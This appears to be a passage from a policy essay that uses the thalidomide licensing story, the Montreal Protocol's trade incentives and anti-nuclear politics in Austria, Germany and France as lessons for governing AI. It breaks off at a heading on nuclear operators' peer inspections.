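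Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor, Leslie Florence, about patients who had taken thalidomide for some time and developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the arms and feet. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had evidently seen the letter too but had not mentioned it in several phone calls. In May she wrote to him that the company had not been forthright about the evidence of nerve damage, an accusation he thought slightly libellous.

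The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy, because if a few months of thalidomide could injure an adult, up to nine months of it might injure a fetus. Doctors had recently learned that several other drugs harmed fetuses or newborns, and paediatricians at the FDA shared her concern. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It would not run another study, but it offered to put a warning on the label.

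Merrell kept phoning Kelsey and told her it wanted thalidomide on sale before Christmas, the best season for sedatives. In September 1961 it brought in doctors who had tested the drug to argue for it. They stopped criticizing the FDA when someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had the data. Kelsey's superiors supported her throughout, and her chief, Ralph Smith, joined her at a meeting with Merrell's Murray about the nerve damage. She later warned officials in a memo that an examiner under this much pressure might give in, and she said in the FDA interview that an experienced bureaucrat would not have written it.

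On 30 November 1961 Murray told the agency that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide, which doctors now suspected of causing birth defects. Merrell formally withdrew its application on 8 March 1962, eighteen months after submitting it. Kelsey believed the company did so of its own accord.

### The harm abroad and the American samples

The manufacturer, Chemie Grünenthal, had sold thalidomide in West Germany without a prescription, and many women took it for morning sickness. The drug damaged the limbs, eyes, ears and internal organs of about 5,000 West German children and at least 10,000 worldwide, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, and many more died before birth. West Germany had no effective drug law, so no official there had Kelsey's power to keep a drug off the market until its maker proved it safe.

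Doctors were slow to find the cause. When the paediatrician Widukind Lenz first questioned the parents of affected children, about a fifth of the mothers reported taking thalidomide. When he asked about it by name, the figure rose to half. Another German doctor, H. Weicker, wrote to American hospitals to ask whether they had seen more of these defects, and only Cincinnati had. Weicker thought thalidomide was on sale across the United States, so he took the lack of cases elsewhere as evidence that the drug was harmless.

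Cincinnati had cases because Merrell had been giving the drug away. The 1938 law let companies send unapproved drugs to doctors for testing, with little supervision. Tantibanchachai reports in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* that Merrell gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant. Merrell had told many of the doctors that approval was close and that they didn't need to worry much about keeping records.

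The FDA knew of only thirty or forty of these doctors, and Merrell's first warning letter, in December 1961, went only to a limited group. The agency asked for the full list in April 1962, days after the heart specialist Helen Taussig came back from Germany and showed Kelsey photographs of the children. Inspectors then set out to visit every doctor.

The official American count was seventeen affected children. US Thalidomide Survivors, a group for people the drug harmed, attributes nine of these to American samples and eight to pills from abroad. It also cites the journalist Jennifer Vanderbes, whose research in FDA records suggests officials missed dozens more. Kelsey never thought the count was complete, partly because nobody knew how many pregnancies the drug had ended.

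### Kefauver's bill

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been investigating the drug industry since 1959. He objected mainly to high prices, and to companies that made small changes to old drugs, patented the results and promoted them with exaggerated claims. By the summer of 1962 his bill was losing support. Kefauver then alerted the press to thalidomide, and on 15 July the *Washington Post* ran Morton Mintz's story about Kelsey on its front page. Both houses unanimously passed a much-altered bill, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October. Time's *Medicine* (1962) credited the law to the national shock over thalidomide, not to Kefauver's three-year inquiry.

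The *Drug Amendments of 1962* introduced full licensing, under which a company could sell a new drug only after the FDA had approved it. The agency's silence no longer counted as permission. It had 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing. The company also had to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug worked, meaning adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. The FDA could ask to see the results of animal tests before anyone gave a new drug to people, and could require companies to keep records of their trials. Doctors had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and get their consent, though they could skip this if they judged it unfeasible or against the patient's interests.

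Only part of the 1962 law addressed the problems thalidomide had exposed. The law required proof of efficacy, but thalidomide was an effective sedative, so this would not have kept it off the market. The requirement came from Kefauver's campaign against useless drugs, while most of his proposed price measures were dropped from the bill. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* dismisses the rules of 1938 and 1962 as "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals. This is a fair warning about relying on animal tests, but the new controls on trials did address a real failure, since in 1961 the FDA had not known who was taking the drug.

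In both 1938 and 1962, a disaster revived a bill that reformers had written years earlier for broader reasons. A disaster can prompt legislators to act within weeks, but they will probably act on whatever proposal is ready. Herder (2023) adds in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* that too much attention to one notorious drug can hide older problems in the agency that regulates it.

### How much depended on Kelsey

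Two colleagues also found faults in the application, so the FDA would probably have sent it back at least once without Kelsey. Her own contribution was to keep asking questions after Merrell had answered the first ones, and to realize, from a report of tingling feet, that the drug might not be safe in pregnancy. She did not foresee missing limbs, and she described her objections as theoretical. Taussig was convinced that the American system would have approved thalidomide for widespread use, which suggests that a less stubborn examiner might have let it through.

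Kelsey's stubbornness mattered because the law gave her the power to act on it. An equally alert official in 1937 could have done nothing about the Elixir until it was on sale, and then only because of its name. Kelsey could stop Merrell from selling thalidomide, but she had no control over the samples, which reached thousands of patients. The drug, the company and the examiner were the same for both sales and samples, so the difference is good evidence that legal power is important.

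Kelsey also needed the news from Germany, because she had only delayed thalidomide. Merrell was already willing to print warnings about both nerve damage and pregnancy, and with a better application it might have won approval before November 1961. The delay protected Americans because doctors in other countries discovered the danger in the meantime, from children whose mothers had taken the drug. If every country had waited, someone would have had to look for the danger deliberately, which Merrell had declined to do.

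The disaster abroad also made Kelsey famous, because Americans could see in Europe what they had escaped.

### What licensing costs

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the 1962 law. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 entirely new drugs a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. He built a model that explained the number of new drugs before 1962 by the size of the drug market and the number of existing drugs. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he blamed the law for the loss of about 25 a year. A comparison with Britain gave his conclusion some support. The United States introduced slightly more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971.

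Peltzman argued that most of the missing drugs would have been useful, because doctors and patients had kept buying the new drugs of the 1950s after they had time to learn how well they worked. He weighed the benefits people lost, and slightly higher prices, against the money they no longer wasted on ineffective drugs. He estimated the net cost as equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on all drug purchases, or $250 million to $500 million a year.

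Defenders of the law can answer that the article deliberately left out drug safety, the public's main reason for wanting the law. Peltzman said that his analysis elsewhere of unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs made the law look even worse. *Need for NAMs*, a review of failures in drug development, notes that some also argue that strict rules make companies choose more carefully which drugs to develop. Peltzman's figures give this argument a little support. Using evaluations by the American Medical Association, he classed 16 of 80 new drugs from 1960 to 1962 as ineffective or as poor value compared with an alternative, but only 9 of 94 from 1964 to 1970. He considered the difference too uncertain to rely on.

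Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market under the old law, so the case is a weaker argument for the 1962 law than it seems. The better argument is that the old law depended on an examiner objecting in time, and left the samples almost unsupervised. It is still hard to say whether the 1962 law's benefits have been worth the delays, because most of the patients who died waiting for a good drug, unlike the victims of a bad one, cannot be identified. Proposals to license AI models like drugs or aircraft involve the same trade-off.

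Regulators can change how they license drugs to reduce the harm from delaying or refusing useful ones. *Peltzman Revisited*, which returns to his question with recent data, estimates that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. Regulators can also attach conditions to an approval. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, but required doctors and patients to register, and women who could become pregnant to use two forms of contraception and take a pregnancy test every month. Doctors now also use the drug against a cancer of the bone marrow.

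## The treaty that protected the ozone layer

The FDA could keep thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but no country could protect the ozone layer just by banning chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) at home, because gases released anywhere spread through the whole atmosphere. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. CFCs don't burn, aren't poisonous in normal use and react with very little. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that this stability was dangerous. CFCs last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Losing ozone would let through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, but in 1974 nobody had measured any loss.

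### The boycott of spray cans

Consumers reacted before governments did. Spray cans were then the largest use of CFCs, and people could easily switch to roll-on deodorants and pump sprays. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest American maker of aerosol sprays, announced that it would stop using CFCs. The company, now called SC Johnson, presents the decision as its chairman doing the right thing. It was also good marketing, since the new labels told shoppers that rival sprays might contain gases "claimed to harm the ozone layer".

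Oregon banned CFC sprays the same month. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported Molina and Rowland's theory but advised the government to wait before regulating. Federal agencies proposed a phase-out a month later anyway, and a national ban on most CFC sprays followed in 1978, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, the political scientist Roger Pielke points out that Congress started with "nonessential" uses, which already had substitutes.

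These steps had a temporary effect. DuPont, the largest producer, said in a 1986 position statement that world output of CFCs stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983. But most European countries still allowed CFCs in spray cans, and demand for refrigeration, foam and solvents for cleaning electronics kept growing.

### DuPont's promise

DuPont at first fought the theory. One of its vice presidents told Congress in 1974 that it was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor (1990). On 30 June 1975, the company advertised in the *New York Times* that if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard from ozone loss, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds." *Du Pont*, Greenpeace's hostile history of the company, contrasts this with a trade magazine's report two weeks later that DuPont's chairman had called the theory "a science fiction tale".

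The advertisement did not define reputable evidence, so DuPont remained the judge of it. The company's doubts were partly reasonable, since the National Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss fell from about 16% in 1979 to between 2 and 4% in 1984. However, around 1980 DuPont also suspended its research on the substitutes that the world would need if those doubts proved wrong, and helped found an industry group to lobby against further rules.

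In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly 40% since the 1970s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists needed two more years to establish that chlorine was the cause. In 1986 DuPont endorsed an international limit on CFCs and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

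Early in 1988, after governments had agreed to halve CFC production, three senators reminded DuPont of its 1975 promise and asked the company to stop making them. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, a panel of more than 100 scientists linked CFCs to a measured loss of ozone over the Northern Hemisphere. On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. Heckert's new letter to the senators gave no date for the phase-out, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

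DuPont kept its promise thirteen years after making it, when a treaty was already going to halve its CFC business. Brigitte Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, found that mostly the same managers ran the company through its main changes of position, so new leadership cannot explain them. But the evidence, the law and the prospects for profit had changed.

### How the Montreal Protocol works

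Governments had signed a framework treaty in Vienna in 1985 that obliged them to cooperate but not to cut anything. On 16 September 1987, in Montreal, 24 countries and the European Community signed a protocol to it with binding limits. Richer countries had to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level, cut it by 20% by the mid-1990s and halve it by the end of the decade. Developing countries that used very little got ten more years to comply.

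The signatories expected these numbers to be wrong, so they included a way to change them. Panels of scientists, engineers and economists review the evidence at least every four years. If the members then decide to speed up the cuts for a chemical already listed, the new schedule binds all of them, even those that voted against it, without new ratification. Adding a chemical still requires an amendment, which each country has to ratify. In London in 1990, the members replaced the 50% cut with a full phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for richer countries to 1996. This procedure is one of the better answers to Tom Wheeler's worry that lawmakers write today's assumptions into law.

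The protocol also restricted trade. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries that stayed outside the treaty, then stop selling to them, and later stop importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Since 1990, richer members have paid into a Multilateral Fund that covers developing countries' extra costs of switching away from CFCs.

### When joining starts to pay

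Without the trade restrictions, each country would have been tempted to let others protect the ozone layer. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the economist Scott Barrett (1998) proved that, in a simple model of this problem, only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation when nobody can force them to. That number depends on the costs and benefits of cooperating.

Suppose there are ten identical countries. Giving up CFCs costs a country 6, and each country that does so makes the ozone layer safer, which is worth 1 to every country, including itself. Trade with each of the other nine is worth 2, or 18 in all. If all ten join a treaty to give up CFCs, each gets 10 + 18 − 6 = 22, compared with 18 if nobody joins. But if nine join, the tenth can stay out and get 9 + 18 = 27. Whatever the others do, a country does better by 5 if it stays out.

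Now suppose members refuse all trade with outsiders. The real protocol restricted trade only in CFCs and certain products, but the logic is the same.

| Other countries already in | Join, free trade | Stay out, free trade | Join, trade restricted | Stay out, trade restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 18 | −5 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 21 | 4 | 15 |
| 5 | 18 | 23 | 10 | 13 |
| 6 | 19 | 24 | 13 | 12 |
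| 9 | 22 | 27 | 22 | 9 |

If members restrict trade with non-members, a country gains by joining once six others have joined, and the gain grows with each new member. When all ten have joined, nobody has to carry out the threat, so no trade is lost.

Below that tipping point, the restrictions make joining less attractive. Barrett (2022) makes the same point about treaties that require countries to change technology, which is very costly for a country if few others do the same. The protocol reduced this risk by taking effect only after at least eleven countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it, so no country would be left in a very small group of members.

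Members must also be willing to carry out the threat, which in the example leaves each of them 2 worse off for every outsider. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, cautions that strong trade restrictions in a climate treaty might be neither believable nor legitimate. With CFCs, members had a selfish reason to restrict trade. If they had kept trading freely, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and exported from there, which would have undone the members' cuts.

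The fund helps countries that would find switching unusually expensive. Suppose nine countries have joined and the tenth would have to pay 20 to give up CFCs. It gets 8 by joining and 9 by staying out, so it stays out. If the fund pays it 2, it gets 10 by joining, so it joins. The other nine then gain 3 each (1 from the ozone layer and 2 from trade), or 27 together, so they can easily afford the payment.

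China and India refused to sign in 1987. Both planned to make many more refrigerators and had large home markets, so the threat of losing trade worried them less than it worried smaller exporters. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members had created the fund. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) claims that the fund gets the least attention of the protocol's features but contributes the most. The timing supports this for China and India, but the trade restrictions were probably more important for South Korea, which exported electronics and appliances.

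Real countries were not identical, and the United States needed less persuasion than the example assumes. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in 1988 that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The same cuts would have brought Americans more than $1.3 trillion in benefits even if no other country had acted.

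### Negotiators and commercial interests

In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, credits scientists and diplomats with persuading governments to act before they had proof. The United States had proposed eventual cuts of up to 95%, while the European Community, whose producers exported a lot of CFCs, at first wanted little more than a freeze. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran the UN Environment Programme, held small private meetings with the heads of the main delegations and presented his own compromise texts, which led to the 50% cut.

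President Ronald Reagan disliked regulation, and in the spring of 1987 some of his officials tried to weaken the American position. Newspapers reported that his interior secretary, Donald Hodel, preferred to recommend hats and sunglasses, which drew ridicule. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for a strong treaty, the president's economists found that the benefits far outweighed the costs, and Reagan sided with the State Department and the EPA. The British government under Margaret Thatcher, a former research chemist, resisted deep cuts in 1987, but from 1988 she campaigned for a full phase-out, and Britain hosted the 1990 meeting where countries agreed to it.

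Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, give more weight to DuPont. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and DuPont had identified promising alternatives that would be harder to make and sell for more. A worldwide limit on CFCs would push customers towards those alternatives, which only a few large companies could supply. On this account, the treaty succeeded because DuPont, the leading producer, could expect to make money from it.

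DuPont's interest in a treaty came partly from a law that Congress had passed in 1977, an official finding and a court case. In 1980, under President Jimmy Carter, the EPA formally found that CFCs endangered the public, which obliged it to act under the Clean Air Act. Under Reagan it did nothing until the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued and won a settlement that set a deadline for a decision. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the administration then knew that without a treaty, American companies would be the only ones barred from using CFCs. Several senators also proposed cutting CFCs at home and blocking imports from countries that did not do the same. Maxwell and Briscoe agree that this threat of domestic regulation helped shape the treaty.

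Scholars also disagree about whether the substitutes or the rules came first. Pielke argues that available substitutes made regulation possible. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson argues that for most uses other than spray cans, industry developed substitutes quickly only after the protocol guaranteed a market. Both are partly right, since the 1978 ban covered products that were easy to replace and the 1987 treaty covered many that were not.

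DuPont's letter of 4 March 1988 is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the commercial account. A company that had planned all along to profit from a ban would hardly have told senators, six months after Montreal, that deep cuts were unnecessary. Commercial interest explains well why DuPont stopped opposing a treaty in 1986, but it explains less well why the treaty went as far as it did. Benedick and Tolba probably made a difference there. Without them, governments would very likely still have agreed on something, because the ozone hole had alarmed the public and American rules were coming anyway. But they might have settled for a freeze and lost some years before tightening it. Reagan's consent mattered because he could have blocked the treaty, though a president less hostile to regulation might have acted sooner.

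### The ozone layer in 2026

By November 2026, countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. Every UN member has joined the treaty. According to the UN's 2022 scientific assessment, the ozone layer was expected to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, a release by the UN's weather agency, WMO, reports that ozone-depleting substances above the Antarctic have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

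The size of the ozone hole still varies with the weather. In 2025 it was among the smallest in decades, but in 2026 it was the seventh-largest in 48 years because unusually strong winds trapped cold air over the Antarctic. A scientist quoted by NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the atmosphere still held as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as it did in 2000.

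Some countries and companies have found ways around the limits. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, used to make foam, were rising when production should have stopped. Scientists used air measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again. The protocol also exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, on the assumption that only 0.5% escapes. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) projects that 3.6% will escape, and estimates that this could delay recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years (IIR, *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*). At their meeting in November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for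 the fund for 2027–2029, but not on new monitoring stations or stronger measures against illegal trade.

### Which parts of the treaty could work for AI

Like frontier AI, CFCs came mostly from a few large companies, which knew more about their product than any regulator did. DuPont, the leading producer, came to favour rules that suited it. AI executives who call for regulation may have similar motives, but DuPont's example suggests that a self-interested company can still support a useful rule.

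Robert Trager and colleagues propose similar trade restrictions for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would certify countries whose AI rules meet a common standard. Members would refuse to import goods that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries the specialised chips they need for training. They take their models from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering, but the incentive works as it did in the Montreal Protocol, because staying out becomes more expensive as more countries join.

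Countries may not lose enough by staying out of an AI treaty to make them join. In the example above, the last country outside the treaty loses 13 by staying out. If staying out also let it build the most powerful AI while the others held back, and it valued that lead at more than 13, it would not join. The Baruch Plan had failed over a weapon that promised that kind of advantage, which no country expected to gain by making more refrigerators.

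The scientific reviews may be easier to copy. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) suggests the protocol's scientific panel as a possible model for an international commission on AI risks. It also warns that much of the relevant expertise is inside AI companies, whereas government and university scientists could measure ozone for themselves. Other writers on AI safety want legal limits that take effect when an AI model reaches a measured level of ability, much as ozone readings prompted tighter limits on CFCs. They concede that such thresholds are hard to set because AI develops quickly.

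Cheating on the ozone treaty also leaves evidence in the air, and scientists in another country can collect it without anyone's permission. Training an AI model leaves no such trace, so inspectors would have to rely on records of chips and electricity, or on access to the companies.

A substitute would also be harder to find for AI. People wanted refrigerators and spray deodorants that worked, and did not care which gas was in them. With AI, the ability that customers pay for is often what makes a model dangerous, since a model that can find software flaws to fix them can also find them for an attacker. Safer training methods could be a partial substitute if they did not make models less useful. A rule requiring those methods would then give companies a reason to invest in them, as the protocol gave DuPont a reason to invest in substitutes.

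## Votes against nuclear power and the industry's inspection of itself

Shoppers helped the ozone layer by giving up spray cans, but they didn't vote on CFCs. Voters had more say over nuclear power, and Austrians rejected it in a referendum. A nuclear power station uses the heat from splitting uranium atoms to make steam, which drives a generator. The fuel stays hot after the reactor stops, so if the cooling fails, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material over a wide area. After an accident in 1979, American reactor operators responded by inspecting one another.

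### Austria's referendum

Nuclear power was hardly controversial in Austria when work began on its first plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube. The main parties, the unions and the employers all wanted it. Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* cites research showing that in the early 1970s more than half the people in the region supported the plant and almost a third did not mind either way.

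Opposition spread after 1975. The government assumed that critics knew too little and organised public debates to inform them, but opponents filled the halls and challenged the invited experts in front of reporters. In January 1978 protests were so strong that the nuclear fuel had to come by helicopter.

Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's Social Democrats had a majority in parliament and could have opened the plant on their own, but he wanted the conservative People's Party to share the responsibility. Its leader, Josef Taus, broke off talks that summer and said safety questions were still open. According to Bayer, the party hoped to win the next election on the issue, as the Swedish opposition had done in 1976. Kreisky then called a referendum, which polls suggested he would win comfortably.

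On 5 November 1978, 50.5% of voters opposed opening Zwentendorf, on a turnout of 64%. The margin was about 30,000 votes out of nearly 3.2 million, so about 15,000 people switching sides would have reversed the result. The plant had already been built, at a cost of about €1 billion in today's currency according to Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf*, but it never opened.

Some voters were judging Kreisky as well as the reactor, because he had hinted that he might resign if he lost. *1974–1978*, an online account by hdgö, Austria's museum of contemporary history, describes how members of the People's Party campaigned especially hard against the plant after that remark. Bayer gives more weight to people who did not vote. Many People's Party supporters favoured nuclear power, but their leaders did not ask them to vote for it, and turnout was low in the party's strongholds. He concludes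 that party tactics did more than the protest movement to decide the vote.

With so small a margin, any of several things could have decided the result. In Vorarlberg, in the far west, 84% voted no, and people there had already campaigned for years against a planned Swiss reactor just across the border. Without the protesters, Taus would also have had no quarrel to exploit.

Parliament unanimously banned nuclear power that December unless another referendum allowed it. Kreisky stayed in office and won his biggest election victory the next year. Public opinion then moved back towards opening Zwentendorf. In 1985 the Social Democrats tried to arrange a second vote, but the People's Party did not agree. The Chernobyl disaster ended the efforts to open the plant a year later. By then, Austrian utilities were finishing a coal-fired power station at Dürnrohr, a few kilometres from the empty reactor.

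### Germany's route from protest to law

In 1975 more than 28,000 people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in south-western Germany, and the state government eventually gave up the project. In March 1979 about 100,000 people demonstrated in Hanover against a planned plant at Gorleben to reprocess used nuclear fuel. Six weeks later the premier of Lower Saxony, Ernst Albrecht, declared that building it was politically impossible. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, calls this the anti-nuclear movement's second significant victory. But Albrecht still supported nuclear power, as did the Social Democrats who ran the national government, so opponents had no large party to vote for.

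Activists helped found Germany's Green party in 1980. German elections give seats in proportion to votes to any party with at least 5%, and the Greens entered the national parliament in 1983. In 1998 only 6.7% of voters chose them, but the Social Democrats needed their seats to govern, and the Greens asked for an end to nuclear power in return. In 2000 the new government and the electricity companies agreed that each reactor would close after producing a fixed further amount of electricity, so the last would shut in about 2022.

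Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the reactors' lives in October 2010. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the cooling at the Fukushima plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Merkel suspended the extension within days and took the oldest German reactors off the grid. That summer parliament voted 513 to 79 to close eight reactors permanently and the other nine by the end of 2022. The last three ran until April 2023 because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused an energy crisis.

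Merkel, a trained physicist, said, "My view of atomic energy has changed since the events in Japan." She was speaking the day after her party lost an election in Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for 58 years, and she blamed the nuclear debate for the defeat. PRI (2011) also reported that a newspaper had obtained the minutes of a private meeting in which her economy minister, Rainer Brüderle, told business leaders that the suspension was a political ploy. Merkel may well have been sincere, but she also had a strong electoral reason to change course.

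*Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions* (Meyer and Schoen, 2015) uses surveys to examine what Merkel gained from her reversal on nuclear power. Before Fukushima, up to 40% of Germans wanted to keep using nuclear power, but afterwards only about 10% did. Merkel's supporters changed their minds more than any other party's. In May 2011, 72% of Germans found the government's change of position unconvincing, but 60% of those who identified with her party found it convincing. Meyer and Schoen conclude that the reversal won no new voters but kept existing ones from leaving. Public opinion therefore limited her choices even though she did not face a national election until 2013.

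Schneider (2025), in *Germany's Energy and Climate Policy as an Ecology of Games*, lists other explanations, including intense media coverage, a growing renewable energy industry and three decades of pressure from the Greens. He points out that Germany's risk of earthquakes and tsunamis was low, so Germans could learn little about their own reactors from the accident in Japan.

Merkel had less personal effect on the final outcome than it might appear. She restored roughly the closing date that the Social Democrats and Greens had agreed ten years earlier, after cancelling it herself. Most of the eight reactors she closed immediately would have used up their quotas within a few years under the original law. A more stubborn chancellor might have kept the reactors running for longer, but would probably have lost office to parties that wanted to close them.

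### Why protests changed less in France

French opponents of nuclear power were also numerous and determined. In July 1977 tens of thousands marched on the building site of Superphénix, an experimental reactor at Creys-Malville near Lyon. A police grenade killed one of the marchers, and construction continued.

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared France with three other democracies in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986). He asked how open each political system was to new demands, which depends on the number of parties, parliament's independence from the government, and new groups' access to ministers and political compromises. He also asked how well each government could carry out its own plans. A government can do this more easily if power is centralised, it controls the industry concerned, and courts seldom overrule it.

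| Country | Open to new demands | Able to carry out its plans | Result by the mid-1980s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | A referendum in 1980 and a limit of 12 reactors |
| United States | Yes | No | Long delays and many cancelled reactors |
| West Germany | No | No | Clashes at building sites and long delays |
| France | No | Yes | Few changes to the programme |

In 1974 the French government launched a plan for dozens of reactors without a vote in parliament. The state-owned company Électricité de France built and ran them. In West Germany, state governments licensed reactors and private companies paid for most of them. Judges could also stop construction, as they did at Wyhl in 1977, so protesters who failed in one place could try another.

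Elections also mattered in France, where voters choose each member of the National Assembly in a separate district, so a party with 5% support everywhere usually wins no seats. The French Greens first won seats in 1997, in an alliance with the Socialists, and the new government promptly announced that Superphénix would close. This looks much like what happened in Germany in 1998, though on a smaller scale, and it suggests that joining a governing coalition influenced nuclear policy more than a large march did.

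Institutions don't explain everything. France had little coal or oil, so giving up nuclear power would have cost France more than it cost Germany, which had plenty of coal. Austria also fits Kitschelt's theory poorly. Bayer applies the same tests and finds a closed system run by two parties and their allied associations, yet Austrian opponents of nuclear power won the clearest victory of all once those two parties fell out. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, studied 18 rich democracies and found that public opinion and conflict among political leaders mattered as well as institutions, in combinations that varied with what a movement wanted.

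France still has 57 reactors, according to DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026). German chancellor Friedrich Merz has called his country's exit from nuclear power "a serious strategic mistake", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Germany rethinks nuclear phaseout*. But in March 2026 he told reporters, including DW's, that it was too late to reverse the exit.

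### What the German phase-out cost

German voters and parties phased out nuclear power, as most Germans wanted, but the policy probably killed more people than it saved. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha trained a model on hourly data to predict how much electricity each power station would produce in given conditions. They ran the model with and without the closures that followed Fukushima. Coal-fired stations and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly because smoke from the extra coal shortened people's lives.

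In an earlier draft, Jarvis and colleagues (2020) estimated a cost of $12 billion and more than 1,100 extra deaths a year. When they used readings from air pollution monitors instead of power stations' reported emissions, the estimated cost of the deaths fell by half, so the exact toll is uncertain. They also estimated that carbon dioxide emissions from German electricity rose by 36 million tonnes a year, or 13%.

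Kharecha and Sato's *Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany* estimates what would have happened if Germany had closed coal plants instead of reactors. It multiplies the nuclear output lost after 2010 by about 14 deaths per billion kilowatt-hours of coal power. By this estimate, Germany could have prevented about 4,600 deaths (range 2,300 to 6,000) and 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 2011 and 2017. Germany's actual emissions rose until 2013 and then fell as wind and solar power grew, so the phase-out did not make German air steadily dirtier, but the air could have been much cleaner if coal plants had closed first.

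Jarvis and colleagues found that the phase-out increased coal use even after they allowed for the possibility, which its supporters can raise, that it led Germany to build renewables faster. The government did raise its 2020 target for renewables from 30% to 35% of electricity after Fukushima. Nobody can estimate the chance of a rare disaster precisely, but Jarvis and colleagues concluded that the benefits of fewer nuclear accidents and less radioactive waste would outweigh the phase-out's costs only if policymakers considerably overestimated the danger of an accident.

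In 2015, 81% of Germans supported phasing out nuclear power. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) suggests that a nuclear accident is easy to picture, while nobody can trace a particular death to pollution from a particular power plant. If AI becomes an important election issue, voters may push politicians to deal with the most vivid danger even when another danger kills more people.

### The accident at Three Mile Island

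On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open on one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. A misleading light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and turned down the emergency supply, and about half of the fuel melted. The building kept in nearly all of the radioactive material, and researchers have detected no effect on anyone's health.

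The same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, where the operators noticed in time. Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which made both reactors, warned colleagues early in 1978 that operators might turn off the emergency water too soon. The company had still not passed his advice on to Three Mile Island when the accident happened a year later, and the operators there did not know of the danger.

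The accident nearly bankrupted the plant's owner and hurt other companies too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year, and other reactors of the same make had to close for several weeks for changes. Within weeks of the accident, company heads began to plan a common safety organisation. A commission appointed by President Jimmy Carter also recommended that the industry set and police its own standards. In December 1979 the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. William Lee of Duke Power was one of the executives who did most to create it, but the industry would probably have set up something similar without him, because the presidential commission and frightened rivals were asking for the same thing.

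### How the operators inspect one another

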